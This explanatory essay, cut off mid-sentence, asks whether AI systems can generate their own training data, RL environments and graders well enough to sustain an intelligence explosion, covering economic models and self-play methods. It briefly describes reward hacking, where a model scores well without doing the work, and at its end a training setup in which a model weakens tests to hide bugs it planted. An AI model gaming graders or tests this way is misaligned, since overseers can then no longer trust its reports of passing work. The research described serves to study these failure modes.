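# Whether automated AI research can remove the data and environment bottlenecks

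## What AI training needs besides compute

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights. It requires compute, the arithmetic operations that specialised chips perform, and material to train on: text to read, examples to imitate, exercises to practise on and a way to mark the results. People used to supply nearly all of this material, but AI systems now produce a growing share of it.

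How fast AI may improve depends partly on whether AI systems can produce everything that training needs besides compute. If they can, the pace depends on chips and algorithms. If some input stays scarce, it becomes a bottleneck, and its slow growth limits progress even when everything else grows fast.

### The stages of training

Pretraining uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It pretrained their successor on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Companies that keep their models closed disclose less, but they seem to use similar kinds of data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for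 Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (data generated by other models).

The number of tokens in a corpus overstates how much a model can learn from it. DeepSeek's engineers removed poor machine translations and the output of weaker models from their corpus because they regard such text as a disguised form of duplication, since it mostly rewords what the corpus already contains.

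Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter run on material chosen for particular skills. The openly released model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained on only about 100 billion, which covered science and reasoning. A relatively small amount of well-chosen text can improve a model. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised one model's score by 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, and by 7.0 points on a multilingual counterpart. The versions with and without mid-training had identical fine-tuning. A second model, mid-trained on 280 billion tokens, gained only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified.

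Fine-tuning requires demonstrations for the model to imitate, either good answers to requests or records of a person or an AI completing a job step by step. These demonstrations are now mostly synthetic chat, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, so AI already supplies much of its own input at this stage. Some developers add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. People still do part of this work. Anthropic, for example, uses crowd workers to choose between answers and to attack its models in search of faults.

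In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Someone has to supply the environment, the tasks and a way to score the attempts, but they don't have to write out the right answers.

The supply of these exercises seems to matter a lot. DeepSeek introduced no new algorithm for the fine-tuning and RL of V4.1-Flash. In the company's own assessment, essentially all the gains from those stages came from larger, more varied and more checkable sets of synthetic tasks and environments.

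### Environments, tasks and graders

An RL environment is the simulated setting in which a model acts. It consists of the actions the model can take and the files, websites or programs that respond. A task is an instruction within that environment, paired with a grader that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for the research institute Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of the Airbnb website. The task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a certain city on certain dates, and the grader checks the answer. An imitation spreadsheet program can host hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one because another code repository is easy to prepare.

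Definitions of "environment" vary. DeepSeek's engineers count it as part of the task, along with the problem and the grader, which they call the "verification system". The grader can be a program that runs tests on code or compares a number with the known answer. For work that is harder to check, such as an essay, a person or another model can grade the attempt against a rubric, a written list of criteria. For such tasks in V4, DeepSeek used rubrics and a model as judge, with only a small set of human annotations.

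Barber and Denain conclude that making tasks and environments has become a key bottleneck, and that extra RL compute may be wasted without enough good ones. Some of their interviewees sell environments, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But how a model learns from a task is an independent reason to take it seriously.

### One coding task from prompt to weight update

Suppose a date-handling library crashes on leap days. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training procedure for tasks like fixing this bug. Each task has a problem statement, a copy of the code repository that still contains the bug, and a grader that can run the code. The grader typically includes tests that fail before the fix and should pass after it, and tests that already pass and should continue to pass.

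The model receives the problem statement through a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. When the model sends a command to read a file, the harness returns the contents. The model searches and edits files, installs a missing package, runs the program, and edits again. When it stops, the grader runs the tests and returns a single number for the whole attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

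One result on its own says little, so the model starts again from a fresh copy of the repository, several times over. Say that it makes eight attempts and two of them pass. The average reward in the group is 0.25. The training program then works out an advantage for each attempt, which measures how far that attempt did better or worse than the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

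The standard deviation here is about 0.43, which gives each successful attempt an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each failed one roughly −0.6. The program changes the weights to make the tokens the model wrote in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, with a limit on the size of each update. The program excludes text the model only read, such as file contents and error messages. The updated model then moves on to other tasks. With this procedure, Du and colleagues raised a Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 64.0% to 70.4% in one harness, and by 5.8 and 9.4 points in two others.

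If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the group average of 1, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. The same happens if all eight fail. Methods in this family train a model by comparing its attempts, so the model learns nothing when all eight get the same result, however much time and compute they used.

### The useful range of pass rates

A group therefore has to contain at least one success and one failure. If the model passes a task with probability *p* and makes *N* independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

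1 − *p*^N − (1 − *p*)^N

as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, set out. Take a task with a 2% pass rate and 64 attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.98 multiplied by itself 64 times, or about 0.27. The chance that every attempt passes is negligible. That leaves about 73% for a group with at least one success. The same formula gives these values for other cases:

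| Pass rate | Mixed group in 8 attempts | Mixed group in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |

More compute can widen this range. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the model would need about 1,300 attempts to reach the same 73%, about 20 times as many as at 2%. If the pass rate is exactly zero, no number of attempts is enough. Repeated failures may also mean that a mistake in the task has made it impossible. One startup founder who spoke to Barber and Denain would want a person to solve such a task blind before trusting it.

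In practice, the interviewees wanted a model to pass a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the pass rate reaches around 70%, a developer may drop the task to make room for harder ones, even though groups of attempts at that rate still nearly always include both successes and failures.

Groups of attempts that mix successes and failures also differ in how much learning signal they provide. Zhu and colleagues count the pairs of one success and one failure in each group. One success in 64 attempts gives 63 such pairs, while 32 successes give 1,024. Their other measures of the learning signal also peak when about half the attempts pass. In their baseline runs on software tasks, with eight attempts per task, only about 26 of the 64 groups in each batch were usable for a smaller model and 31 for a larger one. They moved pass rates towards one half by restarting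 some attempts partway through earlier ones, and the two models then reached roughly the baseline's best scores 2.0 and 1.55 times as fast.

Developers now routinely sort tasks by difficulty. For the computer-operating model in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), they gave each candidate task eight trial attempts and kept it only if some succeeded and some failed. By the arithmetic above, a task with a 2% pass rate survives that screen about one time in seven, so the filter discards many hard tasks that it would keep if it allowed more attempts. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that stalled training runs could usually be traced to tasks that were too easy or effectively impossible, or to flaws in the data or grader that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. The developers filtered their tasks again between major stages, each time removing those that had become too easy for the improved model.

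Tasks therefore stay useful for only a short time. A coding task that suits this year's model may be too easy for the next, whereas a web page can be used to train successive generations of models. If models improve faster, developers will need harder tasks sooner.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Not enough data" can mean several things. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, uses a distinction he credits to Herbie Bradley.

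Data quantity is how much the developer has of the kinds of material it already holds. More encyclopaedia articles would increase it, and so would more coding environments of the same difficulty. Data quality is how well the material demonstrates a skill. Adding expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems raises it, and so does deleting bad solutions. Data coverage is the range of knowledge and skills that appear in the material at all. There is a gap in coverage if, for example, a developer has thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of an analyst building one.

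More of one kind of training input does not make up for a lack of another. For example, a million more finished spreadsheets would still not show which cell an analyst filled in first or why she started over.

### Forecasts with one input

In the single-input picture, effective compute alone predicts what an AI system can do. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the operations, efficiency has doubled, and a run of 10^26 operations with the new method counts as 2 × 10^26 under the old one. This formula leaves out data, which does no harm as long as the supply of data keeps up. But Davidson finds it quite plausible that better data, rather than better algorithms, accounts for a large fraction of the measured efficiency gains. If so, a forecaster who extends the past trend in efficiency is also assuming,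 perhaps unknowingly, that data will keep improving at its past rate.

A software intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating AI progress driven by AI-made software improvements while the stock of chips barely grows. AI systems find better training methods, the resulting models are better researchers, and these find further improvements sooner. Davidson says it starts when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. With chips nearly fixed, almost all growth in effective compute has to come from software efficiency. If efficiency gains depend on fresh data and harder environments that only people can make, then progress is limited by how fast people can make them.

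### The argument in four premises

The case that automated research can escape this limit needs four things to be true:

1. AI systems can generate the data, both text and demonstrations, at a standard that improves the next model.
2. AI systems can build the environments and fill them with tasks of suitable difficulty.
3. AI systems can write graders that hold up when a model under training finds ways to score well without doing the work, a failure known as reward hacking.
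4. Whatever humans must still supply does not bind, meaning that it does not set the pace.

If all four hold, data and environments become endogenous inputs, meaning that the process that uses them also produces them. They still take compute to make, but they no longer limit progress separately from compute and algorithms.

The premises depend on one another. An environment is of little use for RL without a sound grader, and good environments and graders help with the first premise because developers already reuse successful attempts as demonstrations in mid-training. The fourth premise can fail even if AI does most of the work under the other three, because a small human contribution can limit a large automated process if nothing can replace it and its supply cannot grow. DeepSeek has automated much of its task building, an ability its engineers call "far from perfect", but the pipeline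 still uses work sessions and feedback from employees and outside partners. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, makes a similar point in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. His tasks on resisting malicious instructions require experts at attacking AI systems, and the number available to hire is limited.

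Davidson accepts the conclusion with a qualification, expecting data bottlenecks to slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop its acceleration. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a narrative forecast of rapid AI progress, AI systems likewise generate the data and environments for their successors. Transformer reports that the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dispute the conclusion. Sceptics also cite a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of how slowly self-driving cars learned from real roads.

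## When a scarce input stops being a separate constraint

Suppose people keep supplying the same amount of data every year while effective compute grows. Data stops being a bottleneck if AI systems make up for the shortfall, so that capability rises as fast as it would have if human suppliers had kept pace with compute. A forecaster could then go back to predicting capability from effective compute alone.

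If AI systems fall short of this standard, progress might be slower by a constant factor, or it might be bounded, meaning that capability approaches a limit it can't exceed with any amount of compute.

### Slower or bounded

Davidson expects a bottleneck to slow progress by a constant factor. In a footnote to his Forethought article, he imagines an intelligence explosion that takes four months to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. A bottleneck might stretch these steps to six months and 1.5 months. Both steps take 50% longer, but the second still takes a quarter as long as the first, so progress keeps accelerating.

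Davidson argues that once AI surpasses human experts, it can no longer improve its training data by copying them, which makes every later step harder by about the same amount. The argument fails if the slowdown grows from one step to the next. Suppose two successive steps would take four months and one month without a bottleneck. If the bottleneck made the first 1.5 times as long and the second six times as long, both would take six months and there would be no acceleration. Davidson gives a reason to expect a constant slowdown, but he has not measured it.

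The bounded outcome comes from economic models with "weak links", tasks that are essential and hard to replace. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that when tasks complement one another, even infinite output of some tasks gives only finite total output. The paper also simulates the US economy as machines take over more of its tasks. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19% higher in 2060. Jones and Tonetti call these numbers very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each sector's work machines already do.

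In one set of simulations of long-run growth, if people always perform a small set of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines take over everything, growth becomes explosive. Yet output per person is very similar in both cases for the next 75 years. So the tasks that limit output can slow growth for decades, even if machines eventually do all of them. AI research might be quicker to automate than a whole economy, since most of it happens on computers.

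### How feedback loops produce acceleration

Whether AI progress accelerates depends on how strongly each input affects the others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws these effects as a graph. An arrow runs from each input to whatever it helps produce, and the strength of the arrow is an elasticity, the percentage change in the output caused by a 1% change in the input. If 1% more compute raises capability by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity stays constant, ten times the compute gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times the capability.

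The baseline graph has two feedback loops. In one, the current level of algorithmic efficiency affects how fast efficiency improves. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier by supplying tools, or harder by using up the simple ideas. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this loop's elasticity is well below 1, so researchers have had to put in more and more effort to keep progress steady.

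The other loop, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, runs through AI itself. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms faster. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Write *s* for the elasticity of the first loop, *q* for the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and *p* for the response of the pace of discovery to capability. A 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by *q*%, which speeds up discovery by *p* × *q*%. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

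*s* + *p* × *q* > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. If efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement must also double to keep the growth rate constant. The improvement more than doubles when the sum is above 1, so the growth rate rises, and less than doubles when the sum is below 1, so the growth rate falls.

With the illustrative values *s* = 0.3, *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, the sum is 0.7, so progress would slow down unless people or chips were added. If *q* were 1 instead, the sum would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

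Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, because it requires no growth in inputs from outside the loop, such as human labour or training compute. Full automation of research does not guarantee it, because progress could still keep slowing if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold from the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of research, and finds that rising difficulty can also end an acceleration already under way.

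### Data from outside and data from the economy

Cunningham and colleagues then add possible bottlenecks to the graph. Data joins algorithms and training compute as an input to capability. Nothing in this version of the graph produces data, so there is no new loop and the condition stays the same. But the elasticities in the condition may fall. If good training data runs short, a better algorithm may add less capability, which lowers *q*. An acceleration could therefore start while data is plentiful and stop once it becomes scarce.

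Cunningham and colleagues show how this can happen when a training run needs two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them. Suppose each uses half the compute. If AI makes one a hundred times as efficient, the run needs 50.5% of the original compute, so it becomes about twice as efficient. Another hundredfold improvement to the same algorithm would add almost nothing. They call the result a growth spurt.

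Algorithm research provides some evidence of such falling returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human labour kept paying off for longer. The agents' curve comes from a single run.

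On the other hand, they cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that new methods get more out of each piece of data. If so, better algorithms partly make up for a fixed supply of data.

In the economic version of Cunningham and colleagues' graph, data is a product of the economy rather than an outside input. More capable AI raises economic output, which generates more data, which makes AI more capable. "Output" can mean a whole country's output or the revenue of one AI company, which can afford more data as it grows. The calculation assumes that the flow of new data rises in proportion to output. This loop could ease a data bottleneck even if AI never wrote a useful training example, since a richer company can pay more people to write examples. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop inside AI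 research.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) examines the data part of this loop more closely. In its model, data is a by-product of work, like the call transcripts that a support team leaves behind. The data mainly helps to automate the task that produced it, though some can help with related tasks. Automation can be rapid at first, but if the stock of machines is fixed, the share of tasks that people perform eventually falls only as a power of time. If the share were proportional to one divided by time, each halving would take twice as long as the one before. People keep some tasks that machines could do because, at the going price of compute, people do them more cheaply. If the economy can build more machines, the same data loop produces explosive growth in the model.

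In their model, when data does not carry over between tasks, automation goes furthest if tasks are hard to substitute for one another. The economy then has to keep performing the tasks for which little data exists, and this work produces the data later used to automate them. If tasks are easy to substitute, machines can do more of the data-rich tasks, and the others can be left to people indefinitely. This complicates the usual view of weak links, because a weak link can generate the data needed to remove it, provided that someone records the work.

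### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on the core loop, leaving the economic loops out. They rearrange the condition for acceleration into a product of three terms:

return on research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1

The return on research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the stock of chips have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is set to 1.

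For the last term, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7 (the mathematical constant *e*). They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

The middle term is the unknown. For the product to exceed 1, that term must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index would need to make AI research about 15% more productive.

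They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point over those 16 points. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

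The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. The fourfold gain comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated it. Research also speeds up by less than engineering does, because it needs experiments as well as labour. But the effect has probably been growing, so the latest models may add more per point than the average.

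The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training. With tenfold growth instead of threefold, the return on research rises from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Other evidence could push the threshold up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is producing less progress than the calibration assumes, and the threshold should be higher.

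Better data may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency, as both Davidson and Epoch AI point out. The calibration has no separate term for data, so its threefold yearly gain includes whatever better data contributed. If half of that growth rate came from data that people supplied and could not keep improving, the return on research would fall to 0.5 and the threshold would double to about 31% per point.

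In a note for the research organisation METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems fair, since plausible changes to a single input put the current loop on either side of the threshold.

### Adding a direct link from capability to data

In the economic version, AI adds to the supply of data by raising output. But a model can also generate training material for its successor directly. The illustration below adds that link. It is not part of Cunningham and colleagues' work, and its numbers are arbitrary.

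Let compute mean effective compute, so that better algorithms count too, and hold the human contribution fixed:

capability = compute^*a* × data^*b*

data = compute^*k* × capability^*t*

The exponents are elasticities. In the second line, *k* measures how much more data AI systems make when they have more compute for making it, and *t* measures how much more they make when they are more capable. "Data" here is a single number that combines quantity and quality.

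Putting the second formula into the first gives

capability = compute^(*a* + *bk*) × capability^(*bt*)

and solving for capability gives

capability = compute^((*a* + *bk*) / (1 − *bt*))

as long as *bt* is less than 1.

If all four exponents are 0.5, the elasticity of capability to compute is 0.75 ÷ 0.75, or 1. With a fixed supply of data, it would be 0.5. Ten times the compute therefore yields 10 times the capability instead of 3.2 times.

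An extra 1% of compute raises capability by 0.5% directly. It also produces 0.5% more data, which adds another 0.25%. The model is now 0.75% more capable, so it makes a further 0.375% more data, which raises capability by about 0.19%. Each later round of this loop adds a quarter as much as the one before, and the total gain in capability comes to 1%.

In this example, data grows tenfold along with compute. Capability rises as much as it would if people had supplied ten times the data, so data is no longer a bottleneck.

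Now suppose AI is worse at making data, and *k* and *t* are both 0.25. The elasticity is then 0.71, and ten times the compute yields 5.2 times the capability. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, reaching any given level of capability takes 1.4 times as long as it would if data kept pace.

But effective compute does not grow at a steady rate when AI is improving the algorithms. The *q* in the condition for acceleration is the elasticity of capability with respect to effective compute. With *s* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.8, as before, *s* + *pq* is 1.1 when data keeps pace (*q* = 1), so progress accelerates, but it is 0.87 when *q* is 0.71, so progress slows down. So a weakness in data production that only delays progress under steady growth can stop an intelligence explosion from sustaining itself.

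Davidson treats the data problem as multiplying the time each step takes, which leaves the elasticities unchanged. If AI-made data falls further behind as models improve, the problem lowers an elasticity instead, and the conclusion that progress will still accelerate no longer follows. Deciding between these views would require measuring how well AI-made data keeps up across several generations of models. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates even of how much AI companies spend on data.

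### A human input that is hard to replace

The formulas above multiply powers of the inputs together, so more compute always raises capability, however little data there is. This assumption rules out the bounded outcome. To allow for that outcome, the illustration must include an input that machines cannot easily replace.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5 and human work becomes 10% more expensive relative to machine work, a cost-minimising company raises the ratio of machine to human work by only about 5%. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. If the elasticity is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other.

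Suppose making data takes machine input *M* and human input *H*, such as the hours of experts who check whether tasks are sound:

data = 1 / (0.9/*M* + 0.1/*H*)

Here the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. When human input *H* and machine input *M* are both 1, the output is 1 unit of data. If *H* stays at 1 and *M* rises to 10, the machine term falls from 0.9 to 0.09 while the human term stays at 0.1, so the output is 1 ÷ 0.19, or about 5.3 units. With *M* = 100, it is about 9.2 units. The output cannot exceed 10 units however large *M* becomes, because the human term stays at 0.1.

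A 10% human share alone does not create this limit. The table compares the formula with two others that start from the same 90:10 split but have a higher elasticity of substitution.

| Machine input | Data if elasticity of substitution is 0.5 | Data if it is 1 | Data if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 63 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 501 | 816 |

At the start, a 1% increase in machine input gives about 0.9% more data in all three cases, so a company's current split of spending would not show which case it is in. By *M* = 100, however, output in the first column has nearly stopped growing. Doubling machine input would then raise it by about 4%, while doubling human input would raise it by 85%.

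Researchers do not know which column best describes training data, and the answer is unclear even for better-studied inputs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well research labour can replace experimental compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute were strong substitutes in one version of the model and strong complements in the other.

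A limit on data does not necessarily limit capability. In the earlier illustration, with data stuck just below 10, the elasticity of capability to compute falls back from 1 to 0.5, so capability keeps growing, but only as fast as it would with no new data. Capability would be bounded only if compute and data were complements in training too, so that past some point extra compute was useless without better data.

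The limit of 10 also depends on people continuing to do the same share of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between getting more research from the same compute on tasks AI can already do and expanding the set of tasks it can do. The first is like adding automated researchers and corresponds to raising *M*. The paper objects to models in which enough first-year computer science students could outperform a leading AI researcher. In the data formula, likewise, more machine input never replaces the expert.

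Expanding what AI can do raises the limit itself. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the experts' part, the human share falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the limit rises from 10 to 100. With *M* = 100, output rises from 9.2 to about 50. If AI takes over all of the experts' part, the limit disappears.

The speed at which the human share shrinks therefore matters more than its size at any moment. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects a longer wait, because the vast majority of weak links have to be removed before growth speeds up. In the data formula, if the supply of expert hours is fixed and data has to keep growing tenfold a year, the human share has to fall about tenfold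 a year. Reviewers who now check every task would have to check only one in ten next year and one in a hundred the year after, without letting the quality of the data drop.

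## Self-play and tasks that learners set themselves

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017, reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with no human games in its training data. It learned by playing against itself, which is known as self-play. Chess took only four hours of training, according to Transformer.

### How AlphaZero improves

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search program. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. Its weights start out random, so its outputs are useless at first.

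The program then plays games against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, starting with moves the network rates highly, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. It spends more of the search on moves that lead to good positions.

Searching ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60% and another 10%, but the search finds that the first loses the queen three moves later and the second wins a piece. By the end, the search might have spent 10% of its time on the first move and 75% on the second.

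After the game, training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the share of search time each move received, and its estimates of who will win towards the actual result. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds better moves for the network to train on.

People supplied the rules, a perfect simulator and an exact win condition. The simulator lets the program try any move from any position and see exactly what follows. The win condition determines the result of each game without error and with almost no computation. It also corrects the network, because if the network overrates some type of position, the program will keep losing from such positions and training will lower the estimate. Nobody has to supply a suitable opponent, because the program plays itself and so its opponent improves at the same rate.

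### Inventing mazes and obstacle courses

Most skills don't involve an opponent, so something else has to keep the tasks at the right difficulty. Two systems that predate large language models show how a program can do this.

POET, which researchers at Uber built in 2019, trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. It begins with easy ground and makes random changes, such as wider gaps or higher stumps. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers from one course on the others, and replaces a course's walker when another does better. Some of the resulting courses were too hard for walkers that trained on them from scratch, but POET's walkers mastered them after training on other courses.

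PAIRED, from 2020, uses three learners. A designer lays out a maze, and two solvers, the protagonist and the antagonist, each try to get through it. The designer's reward is the gap between them:

reward = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

Both solvers score 0 in an impossible maze and 1 in a trivial one, so the designer gets no reward for either. If the antagonist succeeds 80% of the time and the protagonist 30%, the reward is the difference, 0.5. The designer therefore learns to build mazes that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist has not yet mastered. When the protagonist catches up, the reward disappears and the designer has to find another weakness.

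Both systems can only vary settings that a programmer has provided. PAIRED can move the walls of a maze, for example, but it can't create a logic puzzle. A language model is far less restricted because it can write a new task in words or code.

### Tasks that Python can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single language model to propose and solve coding tasks, with Python as the checker. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. A proposal fails if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs in two runs.

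The system then hides one part of the result. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. In each case the system can check the answer by running code, so the model can set questions that it cannot yet answer reliably.

The model's reward for proposing a task is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the reward is 0.875, and if six succeed, it is 0.25. The reward is zero if all attempts succeed or all fail.

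Zhao and colleagues started from a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although all the practice tasks were code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tests similar to the practice tasks, the smallest model levelled off, but the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

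The "zero" in the name refers only to practice tasks. The models had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and self-play may have partly drawn out abilities they already had. Self-play raised the general-purpose 7-billion-weight model's score from 39.8 to 46.8, about the same as the 46.7 scored by the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions. Self-play added 3.2 points to a Llama model's score, less than the 4.5 points added by training on human-made problems.

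Learning to propose better tasks also contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general-purpose model to solve tasks but not to propose them, it still reached 45.4. Most of the benefit seems to have come from practising on a large supply of checkable tasks.

### Voting on the answer

Python cannot check the answers to most questions. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without an outside checker. They made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The system treats the Solver's most common answer as correct.

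If *p* is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger earns

1 − 2 × |*p* − 0.5|

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. It earns most when half the answers agree, and only 0.2 when nine in ten do. The Solver then trains on problems where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

The vote plays a similar role to AlphaZero's search, since ten attempts together are often more reliable than one. But the vote has no equivalent of a game's win condition to correct it when it is wrong. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Google's Gemini judged whether the voted answers were right.

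| Round | Average mathematics score | Voted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the fourth round undid part of it. A model with 8 billion weights followed a similar path over three rounds, its score going from 49.2 to 53.4, 53.8 and 54.7, according to the project page for *R-Zero*. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round. In these experiments, larger models took longer to decline, but every size that Huang and colleagues followed for long enough eventually got worse.

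Wrong answers don't fully explain the decline. The smallest model started getting worse when 71% of its voted answers were right, while the 4-billion-weight model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes that output less varied or exaggerates the model's biases. They found that using separate models for the two roles helped. When one model filled both roles, its score peaked after the first round and fewer of its voted answers were right.

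*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall across many methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself or for being confident. The paper attributes this to "sharpening", in which training makes the model's most common answers even more common. If six of ten attempts at a problem give 12 and four give 15, training makes 12 more common, even if 15 is right. If the model is usually right when it is confident, it improves for a while. Otherwise it becomes more consistently wrong. The timing of the collapse depended more on what the model knew at the start than on engineering choices.

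He and colleagues also tested rewards based on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. With these rewards, the model kept improving without the collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary.

Later systems try to fix different parts of the loop. *R-Zero* penalises similar questions only within a batch, and *R-Diverse* finds that the Challenger can therefore return to the same patterns in later rounds, which it calls "diversity illusion". *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that develops alongside the Challenger and Solver. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) leaves the task generator untrained, which saves effort, but still derives the correct answers from the Solver's own responses. It therefore seems exposed to the problem He and colleagues describe.

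*Dr. Zero* (2026) brings in outside information instead. Its proposer writes questions for a solver that uses a search engine, so the answers can draw on documents that neither model wrote. As the solver improves, easy questions earn the proposer less reward, so training favors questions that take more steps to answer.

### Breaking and repairing real software

Software offers both outside material and an automatic check. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta real code repositories without telling it how to run their tests. In one role, the model works out how to test a program, introduces a bug that makes some tests fail, and then removes or weakens tests to hide the bug. In its other role, it sees which tests have changed and must repair the program. It succeeds if the repaired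 program passes the original tests.

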